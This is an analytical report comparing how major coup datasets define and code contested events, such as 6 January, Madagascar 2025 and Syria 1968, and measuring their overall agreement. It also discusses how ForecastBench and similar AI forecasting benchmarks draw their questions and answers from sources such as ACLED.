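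Neither label fits the center's rules well. Marshall and Marshall's definition of an auto-coup includes the imposition of an autocratic regime, which did not happen. They define a coup as the work of a "dissident/opposition faction", which hardly describes a sitting president. Powell also complained that the center's list leaves out Gbagbo and Jammeh. The codebook for 1946 to 2018 does omit both men from its auto-coups, and it lists Gbagbo's fall in April 2011 as a removal by rebels.

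Under its rules, Colpus probably does not count 6 January as a coup, because its coups target the "regime leader" and Trump held that position. Powell called the Center for Systemic Peace exceptional among current coup projects for listing the event, which would imply that Colpus does not. But Powell overlooked the Cline Center, which had by then listed it for more than two years, so the remark is weak evidence about any other project.

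### Saudi Arabia, 1964

In the early 1960s King Saud of Saudi Arabia and his half-brother, Crown Prince Faisal, struggled over who would run the government. In March 1964 Faisal took over the king's executive powers, but Saud remained king in name. In November the royal family deposed Saud, and Faisal took the throne.

Ben Hammou, Powell and Sellers (2023), in *Sourcing and Bias in the Study of Coups*, checked how seven datasets cover Syria, Jordan and Saudi Arabia from 1949 to 1968. They first built their own list from English and Arabic newspapers, memoirs, declassified documents and regional scholarship, without consulting the datasets, and then compared it with them. Only Colpus listed any coup event in Saudi Arabia. The other six, including Powell and Thyne, the Cline Center and the Center for Systemic Peace, listed none.

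Colpus's coding of the crisis is less clear. The study's text gives the Colpus label as a failed coup, but its table of totals lists one successful and one failed coup for Colpus in Saudi Arabia during the period. Ben Hammou and colleagues themselves list a successful coup on 26 March 1964. Since the crisis had two stages, Colpus may have an entry for each, and the text may describe only one. A question about whether Colpus records any coup in Saudi Arabia in 1964 would resolve yes either way, but a question about a successful coup would depend on the entry itself.

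Two coding rules are more likely than a lack of news to explain why the other datasets omit the event, because Western newspapers reported Faisal's rise at the time. The first rule defines the target of a coup. Ben Hammou and colleagues note that a regime leader in Colpus can be someone without formal control of the executive, so its coders look for the person who really rules. A change that strips a king of power but leaves him on the throne is easier to recognise as a coup under that rule than under one that looks for the removal of a head of state.

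Second, Powell and Thyne count only illegal attempts, and Saudi Arabia had no written constitution in 1964 that set out how a king could lose power. Senior princes and religious scholars approved both steps. A coder could reasonably see this as a ruling family applying its own customs, or as one faction using its military strength to get their approval.

The Cline Center's earlier coding of Saudi Arabia in 1964 is clear, but it may have changed since the comparison. The center added 47 events in February 2026 after examining Colpus, and this one could well be among them.

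### Syria, August 1968

Two datasets with very similar rules code the second event from the 1960s differently. In August 1968, according to some reports, Ahmad Suwaydani, a former chief of staff of the Syrian army, tried to overthrow the government. Powell and Thyne list this as a failed coup. Colpus examined the event because Powell and Thyne had included it, but left it out after concluding that it was only a plot, which both datasets exclude.

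Chin and colleagues doubted the reports of an attempt because they all appeared more than a week after it supposedly took place and all came from one Lebanese newspaper, al-Nahar, whose politics were very different from those of Syria's rulers. Earlier coverage of trouble in the Syrian armed forces had mainly concerned rumours that several pilots had defected.

Ben Hammou and colleagues found more sources on the case. The newspaper al-Hayat reported fighting between army units in Aleppo on 14 and 15 August. *Le Monde* and the BBC reportedly covered the event within the first week. A Syrian colonel, Abdal Karim al-Jundi, accused Suwaydani of the attempt in an interview with the Egyptian press. Histories by Patrick Seale and Nikolaos van Dam also refer to a real attempt. Colpus cites both histories for other events in Syria but not in the account of this case.

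The new evidence shows more clearly that there was fighting than that Suwaydani took part in it. According to some sources, he had already fled to Lebanon for fear of arrest. The government may have used a real clash to justify imprisoning him. He was arrested in July 1969 and spent almost 25 years in prison.

Ben Hammou and colleagues add that if al-Nahar invented the story out of hostility to the Syrian government, it helped that government by giving it a reason to jail a rival. This makes invention by the newspaper less likely, but the government, which benefited from the story, could still have exaggerated it. Jonathan Powell, one of the study's writers, also co-created the dataset whose entry the study defends. This is a reason for caution but not for dismissing the study, because its argument is based on named newspapers and books that others can check.

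One of the study's tables marks the August 1968 event as absent from earlier datasets. This is probably an error, because the study's own text and Colpus's reply to Powell and Thyne both contradict it. The table also marks the event as missing from Western media, but this is based only on the *New York Times* and *Keesing's*, a digest of world news. Coup researchers use these two sources most, so they could easily miss or dismiss an attempt that neither reported.

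### Tunisia, July 2021

On 25 July 2021 President Kais Saied of Tunisia dismissed the prime minister and suspended parliament, and soldiers kept its members out of the building. He cited an emergency article of the constitution. His opponents called his actions a coup. Saied later ruled by decree, and in 2022 he dissolved parliament.

The rules are fairly clear about how each dataset should code this event, although no entry confirms it. Powell and Thyne would leave it out because Saied was the sitting executive and nobody was trying to unseat him, and Colpus should omit it for the same reason. The Cline Center's definition of an auto-coup covers a chief executive who uses illegal or extra-legal means to disable the legislature, so the event should count there as a successful auto-coup if the center's coders rejected Saied's reading of the constitution. In 2024 the center corrected the date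 of "a coup in Tunisia", but its change log doesn't give the year of the event. The correction could refer to Tunisia's 1987 coup, so it doesn't confirm that the registry includes the 2021 event.

The Center for Systemic Peace would probably classify the event as an auto-coup, which it doesn't count as a coup. The closest precedent is Peru in April 1992, when President Alberto Fujimori closed Congress. Marshall and Marshall list that event as subversion by a ruling executive. But the list's heading also includes the words "Adverse Regime Change", which the codebook defines, for successful coups, as a fall of at least six points in a country's democracy rating or a near-total collapse of central authority. If the same test applies to auto-coups, a power grab with a smaller effect on the rating would not appear in the data at all.

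Datasets can also name different perpetrators when a president clashes with other parts of the government. In Senegal in December 1962, President Léopold Senghor and Prime Minister Mamadou Dia each accused the other of breaking the constitution. Powell and Thyne describe a failed coup attempt by Dia, while Marshall and Marshall list a subversion of the constitution by Senghor in the same month. Both entries may be right, since an attempt against a leader can give the leader a reason to seize more power. Marshall and Marshall's codebook also lists President Erdoğan of Turkey for July 2016, when part of his army tried to overthrow him. A question about a coup "by" or "against" a president could therefore have a different answer from one that asks whether there was a coup.

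### Madagascar, October 2025

In the autumn of 2025, young people in Madagascar protested for weeks over water and electricity shortages and then demanded that President Andry Rajoelina resign. CAPSAT, an elite army unit, sided with the protesters, and Rajoelina fled the country. Parliament voted to impeach him. CAPSAT's commander, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, announced that the military was taking power, and the constitutional court invited him to act as head of state.

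Powell and Thyne's rules favour calling this a successful coup because soldiers, who are part of the state, unseated the executive, and the colonel was still in power a week later. The RAND question on Africa, which quoted their definition, resolved yes on this event. The court's invitation could support an argument that the handover was lawful, but the court acted after the army had taken control.

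The Cline Center's rules lead to the same answer whether the event is labeled a military coup, a popular revolt or both. It could be both because the center often gives one event several labels. Over a third of the 975 events in its registry at the end of 2022 had at least two.

The Center for Systemic Peace might well not have coded this event as a coup if its data extended to 2025. Its codebook excludes popular uprisings, and there is a precedent in the same country. In March 2009, President Marc Ravalomanana resigned after weeks of protests led by Rajoelina, then mayor of the capital, and after army units mutinied and refused to confront the crowds. Marshall and Marshall list this as a resignation due to loss of authority, not a coup.

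Madagascar's two crises differ in that Rajoelina was a civilian and Randrianirina is a colonel. Mali in March 1991 is a closer parallel to Madagascar in 2025. After widespread demonstrations, the military took control, and a lieutenant colonel became chairman of the governing council. Marshall and Marshall also list that as a resignation. They don't count the army's removal of President Manuel Zelaya of Honduras in 2009 as a coup either, noting that Congress then followed constitutional procedure in choosing a successor. They seem less likely to call a takeover a coup when protests came before it or legal approval came after it, and Madagascar in 2025 had both.

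### Guinea-Bissau, November 2025

Army officers in Guinea-Bissau declared on television on 26 November 2025 that they had taken control, three days after a presidential election and a day before the results were expected. President Umaro Sissoco Embaló told French media that he had been deposed, and soon left the country. The officers installed a general as head of a transitional government. Critics suspected that Embaló had arranged the takeover to prevent the announcement of his defeat. Goodluck Jonathan, a former president of Nigeria who was there to observe the election, also doubted that it was a genuine coup.

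If the takeover was genuine, it was a successful coup under all the main definitions. If Embaló staged it, the answer depends on the definition. Powell and Thyne require an attempt to unseat the executive, and officers acting on the president's wishes would not be attempting that. The Cline Center requires a credible threat to the leaders' hold on power, which would also be missing if the president were the only target. But the center might treat the event as an attack on the election, with the president among the perpetrators.

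A staged takeover would not be a typical auto-coup either, because definitions such as Zhu's describe leaders who stay in office past the end of their term, and Embaló left. The rule for staged coups in *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* would probably not cover this case, since it applies when the leader is the only source of evidence, and here the officers announced the takeover themselves.

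The Cline Center lists the event, and in February 2026 it removed a mistaken "conspiracy" label from the entry. The remaining label should be "realized coup", the center's term for a successful coup, but the correction does not state it. Powell and Thyne's entry is unconfirmed, but their dataset has no separate code for a doubtful takeover. Its main file codes successful coups as 2 and failed ones as 1, so coders who suspect an event was staged must either include it as a success or leave it out.

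### Benin and Niger

Two failed uprisings in neighbouring countries show that how an event is coded depends heavily on whether the soldiers announce their aims. On 7 December 2025, a group of soldiers declared on Benin's state television that they had removed President Patrice Talon. Loyal troops defeated them the same day, with help from Nigeria's air force.

The Benin event is the easiest of the eight to code. The perpetrators were serving soldiers, they named the president as their target, and they acted in public. Foreign aircraft helped the government, so the rules on foreign-backed coups don't apply. No source confirms how the datasets coded the event, but it would count as a failed attempt under both Powell and Thyne's rules and the Cline Center's.

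The only possible complication is the Cline Center's low bar for success. Talon stayed free and addressed the nation that evening, so he never lost the ability to direct the government. If the soldiers had held him for a few hours, the Cline Center might have recorded a success, while Powell and Thyne would have recorded a failure under their seven-day rule.

The soldiers who rose up in Niger on 29 August 2026 made no such announcement. The government and the Associated Press called it a mutiny, while others called it a failed coup. Powell and Thyne made a tentative entry that day and said they would code the outcome within a week. The wait matches their seven-day rule, but it did not address the other uncertainty, whether the soldiers wanted power at all.

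The Cline Center's registry ends in early 2026, so it does not yet include the attack in Niger. When its coders reach the case, they will have to decide whether the attackers were trying to change who controlled the government or only to disrupt it. The same question delayed their ruling on the US Capitol attack, but they settled it within three weeks using court records and the participants' own words. Niger's military government prefers to call the attack a mutiny, so it has little reason to publish similar evidence.

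Ben Hammou and colleagues had the same difficulty with an older Saudi case. In 1951 Captain Abdullah al-Mandili tried to bomb the camp of King Ibn Saud and then fled to Iraq. It is still unclear whether he was part of a bid for power or only wanted to kill the king. None of the seven datasets lists the event.

### The codings side by side

In the table, "unknown" means that no source confirms the coding, and the words in brackets give the answer that the dataset's rules or precedents suggest. The table omits Archigos because it ends in 2015 and records only changes of leader, so it leaves out failed attempts.

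| Event | Powell and Thyne | Cline Center | Center for Systemic Peace | Colpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia, 1964 | Not listed | Not listed as of 2023; now unknown | Not listed | Listed; accounts differ on whether it failed |
| Syria, August 1968 | Failed coup | Unknown | Unknown | Plot, so not counted |
| United States, 6 January 2021 | Not a coup | Attempted dissident coup and attempted auto-coup | Accounts conflict: attempted coup, or auto-coup and so not a coup | Unknown (not a coup) |
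| Tunisia, July 2021 | Unknown (not a coup) | Unknown (successful auto-coup) | Unknown (auto-coup, so not a coup) | Unknown (not a coup) |
| Madagascar, October 2025 | Unknown (successful coup) | Unknown (successful coup) | Data end in 2021 (precedents: not a coup) | Unknown (successful coup) |
| Guinea-Bissau, November 2025 | Unknown (successful coup, unless staged) | Listed; outcome unconfirmed (successful coup) | Data end in 2021 | Unknown (successful coup, unless staged) |
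| Benin, December 2025 | Unknown (failed coup) | Unknown (attempted coup) | Data end in 2021 | Unknown (failed coup) |
| Niger, August 2026 | Coup attempt, entered as tentative | Data end in early 2026 | Data end in 2021 | Unknown (depends on the soldiers' aims) |

Some of Colpus's rules have to be inferred. The detailed rules of its predecessor, *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators*, require at least one serving soldier or member of the security forces. But *Achieving Transparency, Traceability, and Readability with Human-Coded Data* describes Colpus as covering both military and nonmilitary attempts since 1946. A lack of soldiers would therefore not be enough to exclude an event such as 6 January, though the identity of its target would be.

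### Which rules cause the differences

The datasets' different rules about the target of a coup explain their disagreements over the US Capitol and Tunisia, and probably part of the one over Saudi Arabia. If Powell and Thyne allowed a legislature to be the target, Saied's suspension of parliament and Trump's part in the attack on Congress could both count as coups.

The perpetrator rule would still matter after that change. The crowd at the Capitol would still fall outside Powell and Thyne's definition, because its members were mostly not state elites, while the Cline Center would still count them as dissidents. In Madagascar, protesters and soldiers brought down the president together, so coders for datasets that exclude popular uprisings have to decide which group was decisive. Foreign perpetrators raise a similar problem, as when the United States removed Venezuela's president, Nicolás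 Maduro.

Powell and Thyne's dataset and Colpus both require a visible move against the government, but they code Syria differently because they differ on whether one took place. Plots can also be hard to distinguish from attempts within a single dataset. The Cline Center, for example, reclassified its Brazilian case of December 2022 from attempt to conspiracy.

How long the plotters held power does not clearly decide the coding of any of the eight events. The attempts in Benin and Niger collapsed within about a day, and the new rulers of Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau stayed in power well past both the seven-day and one-month thresholds. The rule matters in a narrow range of cases, when plotters remove a leader for a few days, as in the Soviet Union in 1991 and Venezuela in 2002.

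The main problem in Syria, Guinea-Bissau and Niger is doubtful evidence, so two datasets with identical rules could still code these events differently. It is unclear whether Suwaydani led the fighting in Aleppo, whether Embaló had an agreement with his officers, or what the soldiers in Niamey planned to do if they captured the palace.

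## How far do the datasets disagree overall?

Individual cases show why datasets disagree but not how often, because researchers mostly write about contested cases. Measuring overall disagreement requires comparing whole datasets, as Powell and Thyne did when they built their own.

### Merging fourteen lists

Powell and Thyne first pooled the 14 earlier lists whose definitions they had compared. The pool held 2,141 entries for 1950 to 2006, many without a month or day. They merged 882 entries with others that gave fuller dates, which left 1,259 alleged coups to check.

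At least two lists gave the same exact date and outcome for 377 of these events, which were easy to confirm in historical documents. Powell and Thyne searched newspapers and other records for the rest and could confirm only 73 more. The other 809 did not meet their definition. Their summary table lists 811 such events instead of 809 and gives their share as 64.5%.

| Why the entry failed | Events | Share of failures |
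|---|---|---|
| No evidence that the event happened | 171 | 21.1% |
| No overt attempt, mostly plots and rumours | 167 | 20.6% |
| Fighting by rebels or insurgents | 153 | 18.9% |
| Too little detail to identify the event | 89 | 11.0% |
| The chief executive seized extra power | 52 | 6.4% |
| The target was not the chief executive | 46 | 5.7% |
| The attempt was legal | 45 | 5.6% |
| Popular protest | 43 | 5.3% |
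| Assassination attempt without a wider conspiracy | 25 | 3.1% |
| Action by foreign governments or mercenaries | 18 | 2.2% |

The article's text gives 139 unidentifiable events, but 89 matches the published percentage and makes the reasons add up to 809.

Powell and Thyne call these entries "false positives", but stress that the label applies only under their own definition and that most of the entries fit the original author's intentions. The table supports this, since eight of the ten reasons, covering 549 events or about two thirds of the failures, concern the kind of event. For example, some lists included the 1981 offensive by the FMLN, a rebel movement in El Salvador. The offensive did take place, but Powell and Thyne excluded it because no part of the government helped the rebels.

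The remaining 260 failures come from problems with evidence or record-keeping. A few of the 171 untraceable events seem to be typing errors, such as a wrong country or year. Others may be real events that Powell and Thyne couldn't find in the sources they could read. They suspect this of events on Edward Luttwak's list, since he probably drew on his own experience of foreign policy. Missing dates caused the other 89 failures. For instance, Arthur Banks's list has one successful coup in the Dominican Republic in 1961, with no month or day. Other lists have coups there on three different dates that year, so nobody can tell which one Banks meant.

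The share of entries that failed ranged from 16% for Morris Janowitz's list to 49% for a list of coups in the Americas by Erika Moreno and colleagues, where the most common reason was rebel fighting. Missing dates caused more than half of the failures in five of the 14 lists, so a high failure rate doesn't always mean a loose definition. Marshall and Marshall's 2007 list, an earlier version of the Center for Systemic Peace's data, had 434 entries, of which 29% failed, mainly because they were plots or untraceable events.

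After adding seven cases of their own, Powell and Thyne listed 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded and 230 failed.

The 64.5% failure rate overstates the disagreement that a question writer faces today. The pooled list counted an event recorded by only one author as much as an event on ten lists, and no benchmark would use such a pool to settle a question. The 29% for Marshall and Marshall is closer to the practical problem of how often one respected list includes an event that another leaves out.

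### Looking for coups without the lists

Powell and Thyne found very few coups that all 14 earlier lists had missed. Either those lists were nearly complete, or everyone had used the same sources. The second explanation is plausible, since 77% of the sources cited in Powell and Thyne's dataset come from the *New York Times*.

They tested for biased coverage by checking whether the untraceable events clustered in particular regions or years, and found no statistically significant pattern. Ben Hammou and colleagues object that this test can't detect a bias the lists share, because the new list and the old ones will miss the same events everywhere if they rely on similar newspapers.

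Some other coup lists, like the Cline Center's, borrow from existing ones. The Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook 2015* (2015) records that its compilers checked their list against Powell and Thyne's in 2011 and added some cases as a result. Colpus grew out of a dataset that started from Powell and Thyne's.

Ben Hammou and colleagues listed coup events in three Middle Eastern countries from 1949 to 1968 without consulting any dataset. They searched in English and Arabic for words such as "coup" and "conspiracy", and for "arrests" and "resign" in case a report described a coup in other terms. They found 62 possible events, with 37 in Syria, 14 in Jordan and 11 in Saudi Arabia.

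Their comparison covers the four datasets already introduced, a 2014 list by Singh, a list by Bjørnskov and Rode, and the Coup Agency and Mechanisms dataset. The table gives the datasets' counts for Syria and Jordan. A dash means that the dataset doesn't cover plots. No dataset lists a successful coup in Jordan.

| Dataset | Syria: successful | Syria: failed | Syria: plots | Jordan: failed | Jordan: plots |
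|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | 6 | 3 | – | 2 | – |
| Center for Systemic Peace | 7 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Cline Center | 11 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Singh | 7 | 5 | – | 1 | – |
| Bjørnskov and Rode | 6 | 2 | – | 1 | – |
| Colpus | 12 | 6 | – | 2 | – |
| Coup Agency and Mechanisms | 6 | 3 | – | 2 | – |
| Ben Hammou and colleagues | 12 | 6 | 19 | 2 | 12 |

The seven datasets list between 8 (Bjørnskov and Rode) and 18 (Colpus) successful and failed coups in Syria. A forecaster calculating a base rate for Syria in this period would get 0.4 coups a year from Bjørnskov and Rode and 0.9 from Colpus.

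Part of this gap comes from the years covered. Three of Syria's twelve successful coups took place in 1949, and Powell and Thyne's list starts in 1950, so their 6 should be compared with 9. Another part may come from how teams divide up a crisis. Ben Hammou and colleagues list three successful coups and a failed one in Syria between 28 March and 13 April 1962. A team that treated these weeks as one or two events would count fewer coups without disputing any of the facts.

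Ben Hammou and colleagues conclude that existing data on successful and failed coups are largely adequate. All twelve successful coups in Syria were already in at least one earlier dataset and in the Western press. But a benchmark normally relies on one dataset, and three of the seven datasets include only half of these coups.

The gap is much bigger for plots. The study found 40 plots and rumours across the three countries, while the Center for Systemic Peace and the Cline Center list six each. Their definitions are broad enough to include more, so the difference comes from sources. Every plot in the two datasets had appeared in the *New York Times* or *Keesing's*, and neither dataset includes any plots known only from memoirs, declassified files and regional histories. After the assassination of Jordan's King Abdullah in 1951, for example, one group of officers planned to bring Prince Talal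 back from Switzerland and put him on the throne, while the commander of the Palace Guard planned to seize the palace for Talal's brother. Neither plot is in any of the seven datasets.

A sample of three authoritarian countries in one region doesn't show how complete the data are elsewhere. Governments may also have invented some of the 40 plots. Many of the best sources on plots become public only decades later, too late to settle a forecasting question. In practice, the answer to a question about coup plots depends on whether a plot is reported in the newspapers that a dataset's coders read.

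The data appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* has about 126 pages on failed coup attempts from Powell and Thyne's list and about four on failed attempts missing from it. This suggests that the list has few gaps, although the coders started from that same list.

### Comparing today's totals

The two most widely used lists have grown at different speeds.

| List | Successful | Failed | Plots | Total |
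|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne, 1950–2010 | 227 | 230 | – | 457 |
| Powell and Thyne, to about 2024 | 245 | 246 | – | 491 |
| Cline Center, version 2.1.3 (February 2024) | 443 | 352 | 205 | 1,000 |
| Cline Center, version 2.2.2 (February 2026) | 472 | 408 | 281 | 1,161 |

The figures in the second row come from the working paper *coups and regimes*. An intermediate release with data up to 2015 had 474 entries, according to the data documentation *Count of coups by Powell and Thyne*.

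The Cline Center lists 472 successful coups, nearly twice Powell and Thyne's 245. Most of the gap comes from the Cline Center's broader definition, which includes revolts, rebel victories and foreign-backed takeovers, so it is largely consistent with the finding that datasets rarely miss successes. Auto-coups account for only about 30 of the 227 extra successes, going by the center's figures for 2022. The Cline Center's data also start five years earlier and end about two years later.

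Between the two Cline Center releases, successful coups grew by 7%, failed attempts by 16% and plots by 37%. Little of this growth came from new events. According to the Cline Center's version log, 113 of the 161 additions came from examining Colpus and the events that Powell and Thyne had discarded. Plots grew most and successful coups least, which fits the Middle Eastern evidence, in which plots were the least complete category and successful coups the most complete. A base rate for coup plots calculated in early 2024 would have been out of date two years later, mainly because coders had re-examined past events.

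Totals for Archigos are harder to compare because it counts leaders rather than coups. Zhu compares about 145 irregular exits in Archigos between 1945 and 2015 with 245 successful coups in Powell and Thyne's data between 1950 and 2024. The different periods can't explain the gap, since Powell and Thyne had already counted 227 successes by 2010. The definitions can't explain it either, because a successful coup should normally give the deposed leader an irregular exit, and Archigos also counts assassinations and revolts. Zhu's figure may cover only some of the leaders in Archigos. Measuring how far the two datasets disagree would require matching them leader by leader.

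### How to measure agreement

Two lists can have the same total and share hardly any events, so they have to be compared event by event. The comparison should include only the years and countries that both lists cover. Otherwise, an event may be missing just because the list starts later, as with Syria in 1949.

The researcher then needs a rule for when two entries count as the same event, such as the same country and dates no more than a week apart. A simpler method divides history into country-months and checks whether each list has a coup in each one. But this method merges Syria's four events of spring 1962 into two, one for March and one for April. It also counts two disagreements instead of one match if one list dates a coup to 31 March and another dates it to 1 April.

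Suppose list A has 100 coups, list B has 120, and 80 coups are on both. Both lists cover the same 10,000 country-months, and neither has more than one coup in any country-month.

| | On list B | Not on list B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On list A | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not on list A | 40 | 9,860 | 9,900 |
| Total | 120 | 9,880 | 10,000 |

Four common measures describe this table very differently:

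- Raw agreement is the share of country-months that the lists treat alike: (80 + 9,860) / 10,000, or 99.4%.
- Overlap is the number of shared events divided by the number on either list: 80 / (80 + 20 + 40), or 57%.
- Positive agreement is twice the shared events divided by the sum of the two totals: 160 / 220, or 73%.
- Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond what chance would produce, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Here it is about 0.72.

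Calculating kappa requires the agreement expected by chance. If both teams had assigned coups to months at random, they would both mark a given month with probability 0.01 × 0.012 and both leave it blank with probability 0.99 × 0.988, for a total of 0.97824. Kappa is the actual agreement minus this figure, divided by the largest value that difference could take: (0.994 − 0.97824) / (1 − 0.97824).

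Raw agreement is high because most countries have no coup in most months, and the lists agree about all of those months. Raw agreement also depends on the unit of time. If we counted country-years instead of months, and the same events fell in separate country-years, there would be about 833 units. Raw agreement would drop to 92.8% and kappa to 0.69, while overlap would stay at 57%.

If a benchmark asked one question for every country-month, the choice of list would change only 60 of its 10,000 answers. But those 60 would make up 43% of the 140 questions that resolve yes under at least one list.

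Powell and Thyne's reconciliation allows a rough estimate of these measures for two real lists. Of the 434 events on Marshall and Marshall's 2007 list, 310 met Powell and Thyne's definition. Powell and Thyne confirmed 450 events up to 2006, so the two lists contain 574 distinct events, with an overlap of 54% and a positive agreement of 70%. On their own measure, which they call accuracy, Powell and Thyne give Marshall and Marshall 79.8%. Accuracy is a form of raw agreement, because a list gets credit for leaving out events that other lists wrongly included.

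The 54% is probably too low for the current lists. Marshall and Marshall's 2007 list started in 1960, so it couldn't include the coups of the 1950s, and the Center for Systemic Peace later added cases from Powell and Thyne. Kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for this kind of borrowing, so a high kappa between two coup datasets is weaker evidence than one between two people who worked separately.

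### The same problem in data on violence

Datasets of political violence disagree too, on a far larger scale. *CEHA* (Bai, Lu and colleagues, 2024) lists the sizes of the main ones. The Armed Conflict Location and Event Dataset (ACLED) has about 1.3 million events for 1997 to 2024, the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) has about 350,000 for 1989 to 2023, and the Social Conflict Analysis Database (SCAD) has about 20,000 for Africa and Latin America from 1990 to 2016.

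Much of the gap between ACLED and UCDP comes from their definitions. ACLED includes protests and riots as well as battles, explosions and attacks on civilians, while UCDP's event data cover only organised violence within formal armed conflicts, according to *Mapping the long-term trajectories of political violence in Africa* (2026). UCDP also requires at least one death, according to *Common indicators hurt armed conflict prediction* (2025), so a gun battle in which nobody dies can be an event in ACLED but not in UCDP.

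SCAD's scope is closer to ACLED's, so differences between those two depend more on sources. Ben Hammou and colleagues describe a 2018 study of protests in Nigeria by Demarest and Langer, in which SCAD had far fewer events than ACLED and favoured violent ones. SCAD relied on international media available online. ACLED used African news sources, but Demarest and Langer found 686 more events than ACLED by reading printed local newspapers. A dataset of protests in Egypt based only on local media also missed events that activists had recorded.

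*Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (Razakason, Racek and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of UCDP's media-based records from Afghanistan with military reports. The casualty figures were fairly accurate, but the locations were less accurate at finer scales, especially in remote areas. A question about deaths in a whole province can therefore be resolved more reliably than one about an attack on a particular village.

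Coup questions usually depend on whether a coup will happen, and for most countries in most years the answer is the same under every list. But questions about violence often depend on whether a count will pass a threshold, such as 100 events in Nigeria next month. ACLED's count could pass it while UCDP's stays well below, even if the two teams agree about every incident they both record. ACLED's count for a recent month also tends to rise as late reports arrive.

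The same event can count as both a coup and an armed conflict. Powell and Thyne found 38 events in a widely used armed conflict dataset from Uppsala and the Peace Research Institute Oslo that they thought were best described as coups. A question about whether a new armed conflict will begin could therefore resolve yes because of a coup.

Even people who work from the same definition may agree only moderately. Bai and colleagues asked experts on the Horn of Africa to judge whether short texts described a specific, violent event in the region. In a first trial, the average kappa between pairs of experts was 0.31. After the researchers clarified the ambiguous cases and added examples, kappa rose to 0.63 in a second trial. But the trials used only 10 and 20 shared texts, and the researchers dropped one annotator who often disagreed with the rest, so clearer wording may explain only part of the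 improvement.

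## Where do current AI forecasting benchmarks get their answers?

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, takes its questions and answers from nine sources. They include ACLED but no coup dataset, though questions about coups can come from the four forecasting platforms among them. Other benchmarks rely on Metaculus, prediction markets or questions written by AI systems. A different party defines the event in each case, and the model is not always shown the definition.

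### How ForecastBench makes its questions

Every night a program adds questions to ForecastBench's question bank and updates the answers to existing ones. Karger and colleagues divide the sources into markets, where people have already written questions and are forecasting or trading on them, and datasets, from which the program writes its own questions. The counts below are from the benchmark's 2024 launch.

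| Source | Type | What it is | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Market | Crowd-forecasting programme | 18 |
| Manifold | Market | Prediction market with play money | 405 |
| Metaculus | Market | Forecasting platform | 722 |
| Polymarket | Market | Prediction market, where traders bet on outcomes and the price serves as a probability | 915 |
| ACLED | Dataset | Political violence and protests | 3,220 |
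| DBnomics | Dataset | Public statistics, including weather records | 52 |
| FRED | Dataset | Economic data from the US Federal Reserve system | 166 |
| Wikipedia | Dataset | Tables such as chess rankings | 428 |
| Yahoo Finance | Dataset | Share prices | 509 |

ACLED supplied half of the questions in this bank, including 96% of those on security and defence. ACLED's share of each forecasting round is smaller because the program samples equally from the sources. By August 2026 a round had 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions, according to *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's scores (Dominus, 2026). An even split among the five datasets would give ACLED about 50 questions.

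The program turns a row of data into a question by filling in a template. Karger and colleagues give the example of whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% over this month's value by a certain date. If ACLED recorded 20 protests this month, the answer is yes if the count reaches 22 or more. Forecasters give up to eight probabilities for each dataset question, for dates between a week and ten years ahead. The question file includes the latest value of the series, so forecasters know the starting point.

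ForecastBench set the 10% threshold, but its question template relies on ACLED's definition of a protest without stating it. ACLED's researchers apply a global methodology together with country-specific rules, so the same template can have slightly different meanings in two countries. This problem hardly arises for many other dataset questions. One is whether the average temperature at a weather station in Abbeville, France, will be higher on a given date than on the day forecasts are due, and few people would dispute the temperature reading.

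Karger and colleagues also had an AI model, GPT-4o mini, screen the bank for poor questions. It rejected 33 of the 405 from Manifold and none of the 4,375 from datasets. The lack of dataset rejections is unsurprising because template questions are clearly worded, but a model that sees only the question can't find problems in the codebook.

### How ForecastBench fetches its answers

When the date in a dataset question arrives, ForecastBench scores the forecasts against the latest available figure. For a market question, it uses the platform's ruling. Until the platform has ruled, the original design uses the previous day's crowd forecast as a provisional answer. ForecastBench therefore leaves doubtful cases to its sources. For example, ACLED's researchers decide whether a gathering was a protest when they enter it in the data, before ForecastBench reads the total.

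ForecastBench's market questions have two sets of resolution criteria, the source platform's and ForecastBench's own. Karger and colleagues give the example of a Metaculus question about whether the Cavendish banana will lose its dominance of world banana exports. Under Metaculus's criteria, this happens if the Cavendish makes up less than 50% of annual exports in any year from 2018 to 2034. Under ForecastBench's, the question resolves to whatever Metaculus decides. The survey that collected human forecasts displayed both sets. They normally give the same answer, but if Metaculus misread its own criteria, ForecastBench would score every forecast against the wrong answer.

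When a source publishes its data late, the answer is delayed too. The Abbeville question resolves to the figure on the provider's page "once the data is published", and its last resolution date is in July 2034. Read literally, the question would never resolve if the provider discontinued the series. ForecastBench's rule for filling gaps applies to missing forecasts, not missing source data. In the original design, a model that skipped a dataset question received a forecast of 0.5, and one that skipped a market question received the crowd's forecast.

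The loss of part of a source is harder to notice, because the source still publishes figures. In June 2025 ACLED lost a partner whose data, mostly from the north of the country, had contributed about 65% of its events in Benin. Suppose ACLED had recorded 100 events there the month before, 65 of them through the partner. Without the partner, the same amount of violence would produce a count of 35, and twice as much would produce only 70. A question about a 10% rise would resolve no even if violence had doubled.

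A source that disappears and returns can cause the opposite error. ACLED's data for Cameroon lack a key source for April and August 2025 and from October 2025 onward. That source accounts for about 18% of events. If violence stayed steady, a count of 82 in April would become 100 in May, a 22% rise and enough for a yes on a 10% template. These examples assume that ACLED has not filled the gaps by the time the question resolves. Researchers who test language models on conflict outside ForecastBench face the same risk if they use ACLED as ground truth, the record that a test treats as correct.

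### The ForecastBench leaderboard in 2026

ForecastBench still used ACLED as a source in the summer of 2026. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed it among the benchmark's five datasets, as did the research group Epoch AI in its description of the benchmark, and Dominus listed it in August. The institute planned to update the dataset questions in the autumn, which could change the templates or the sources.

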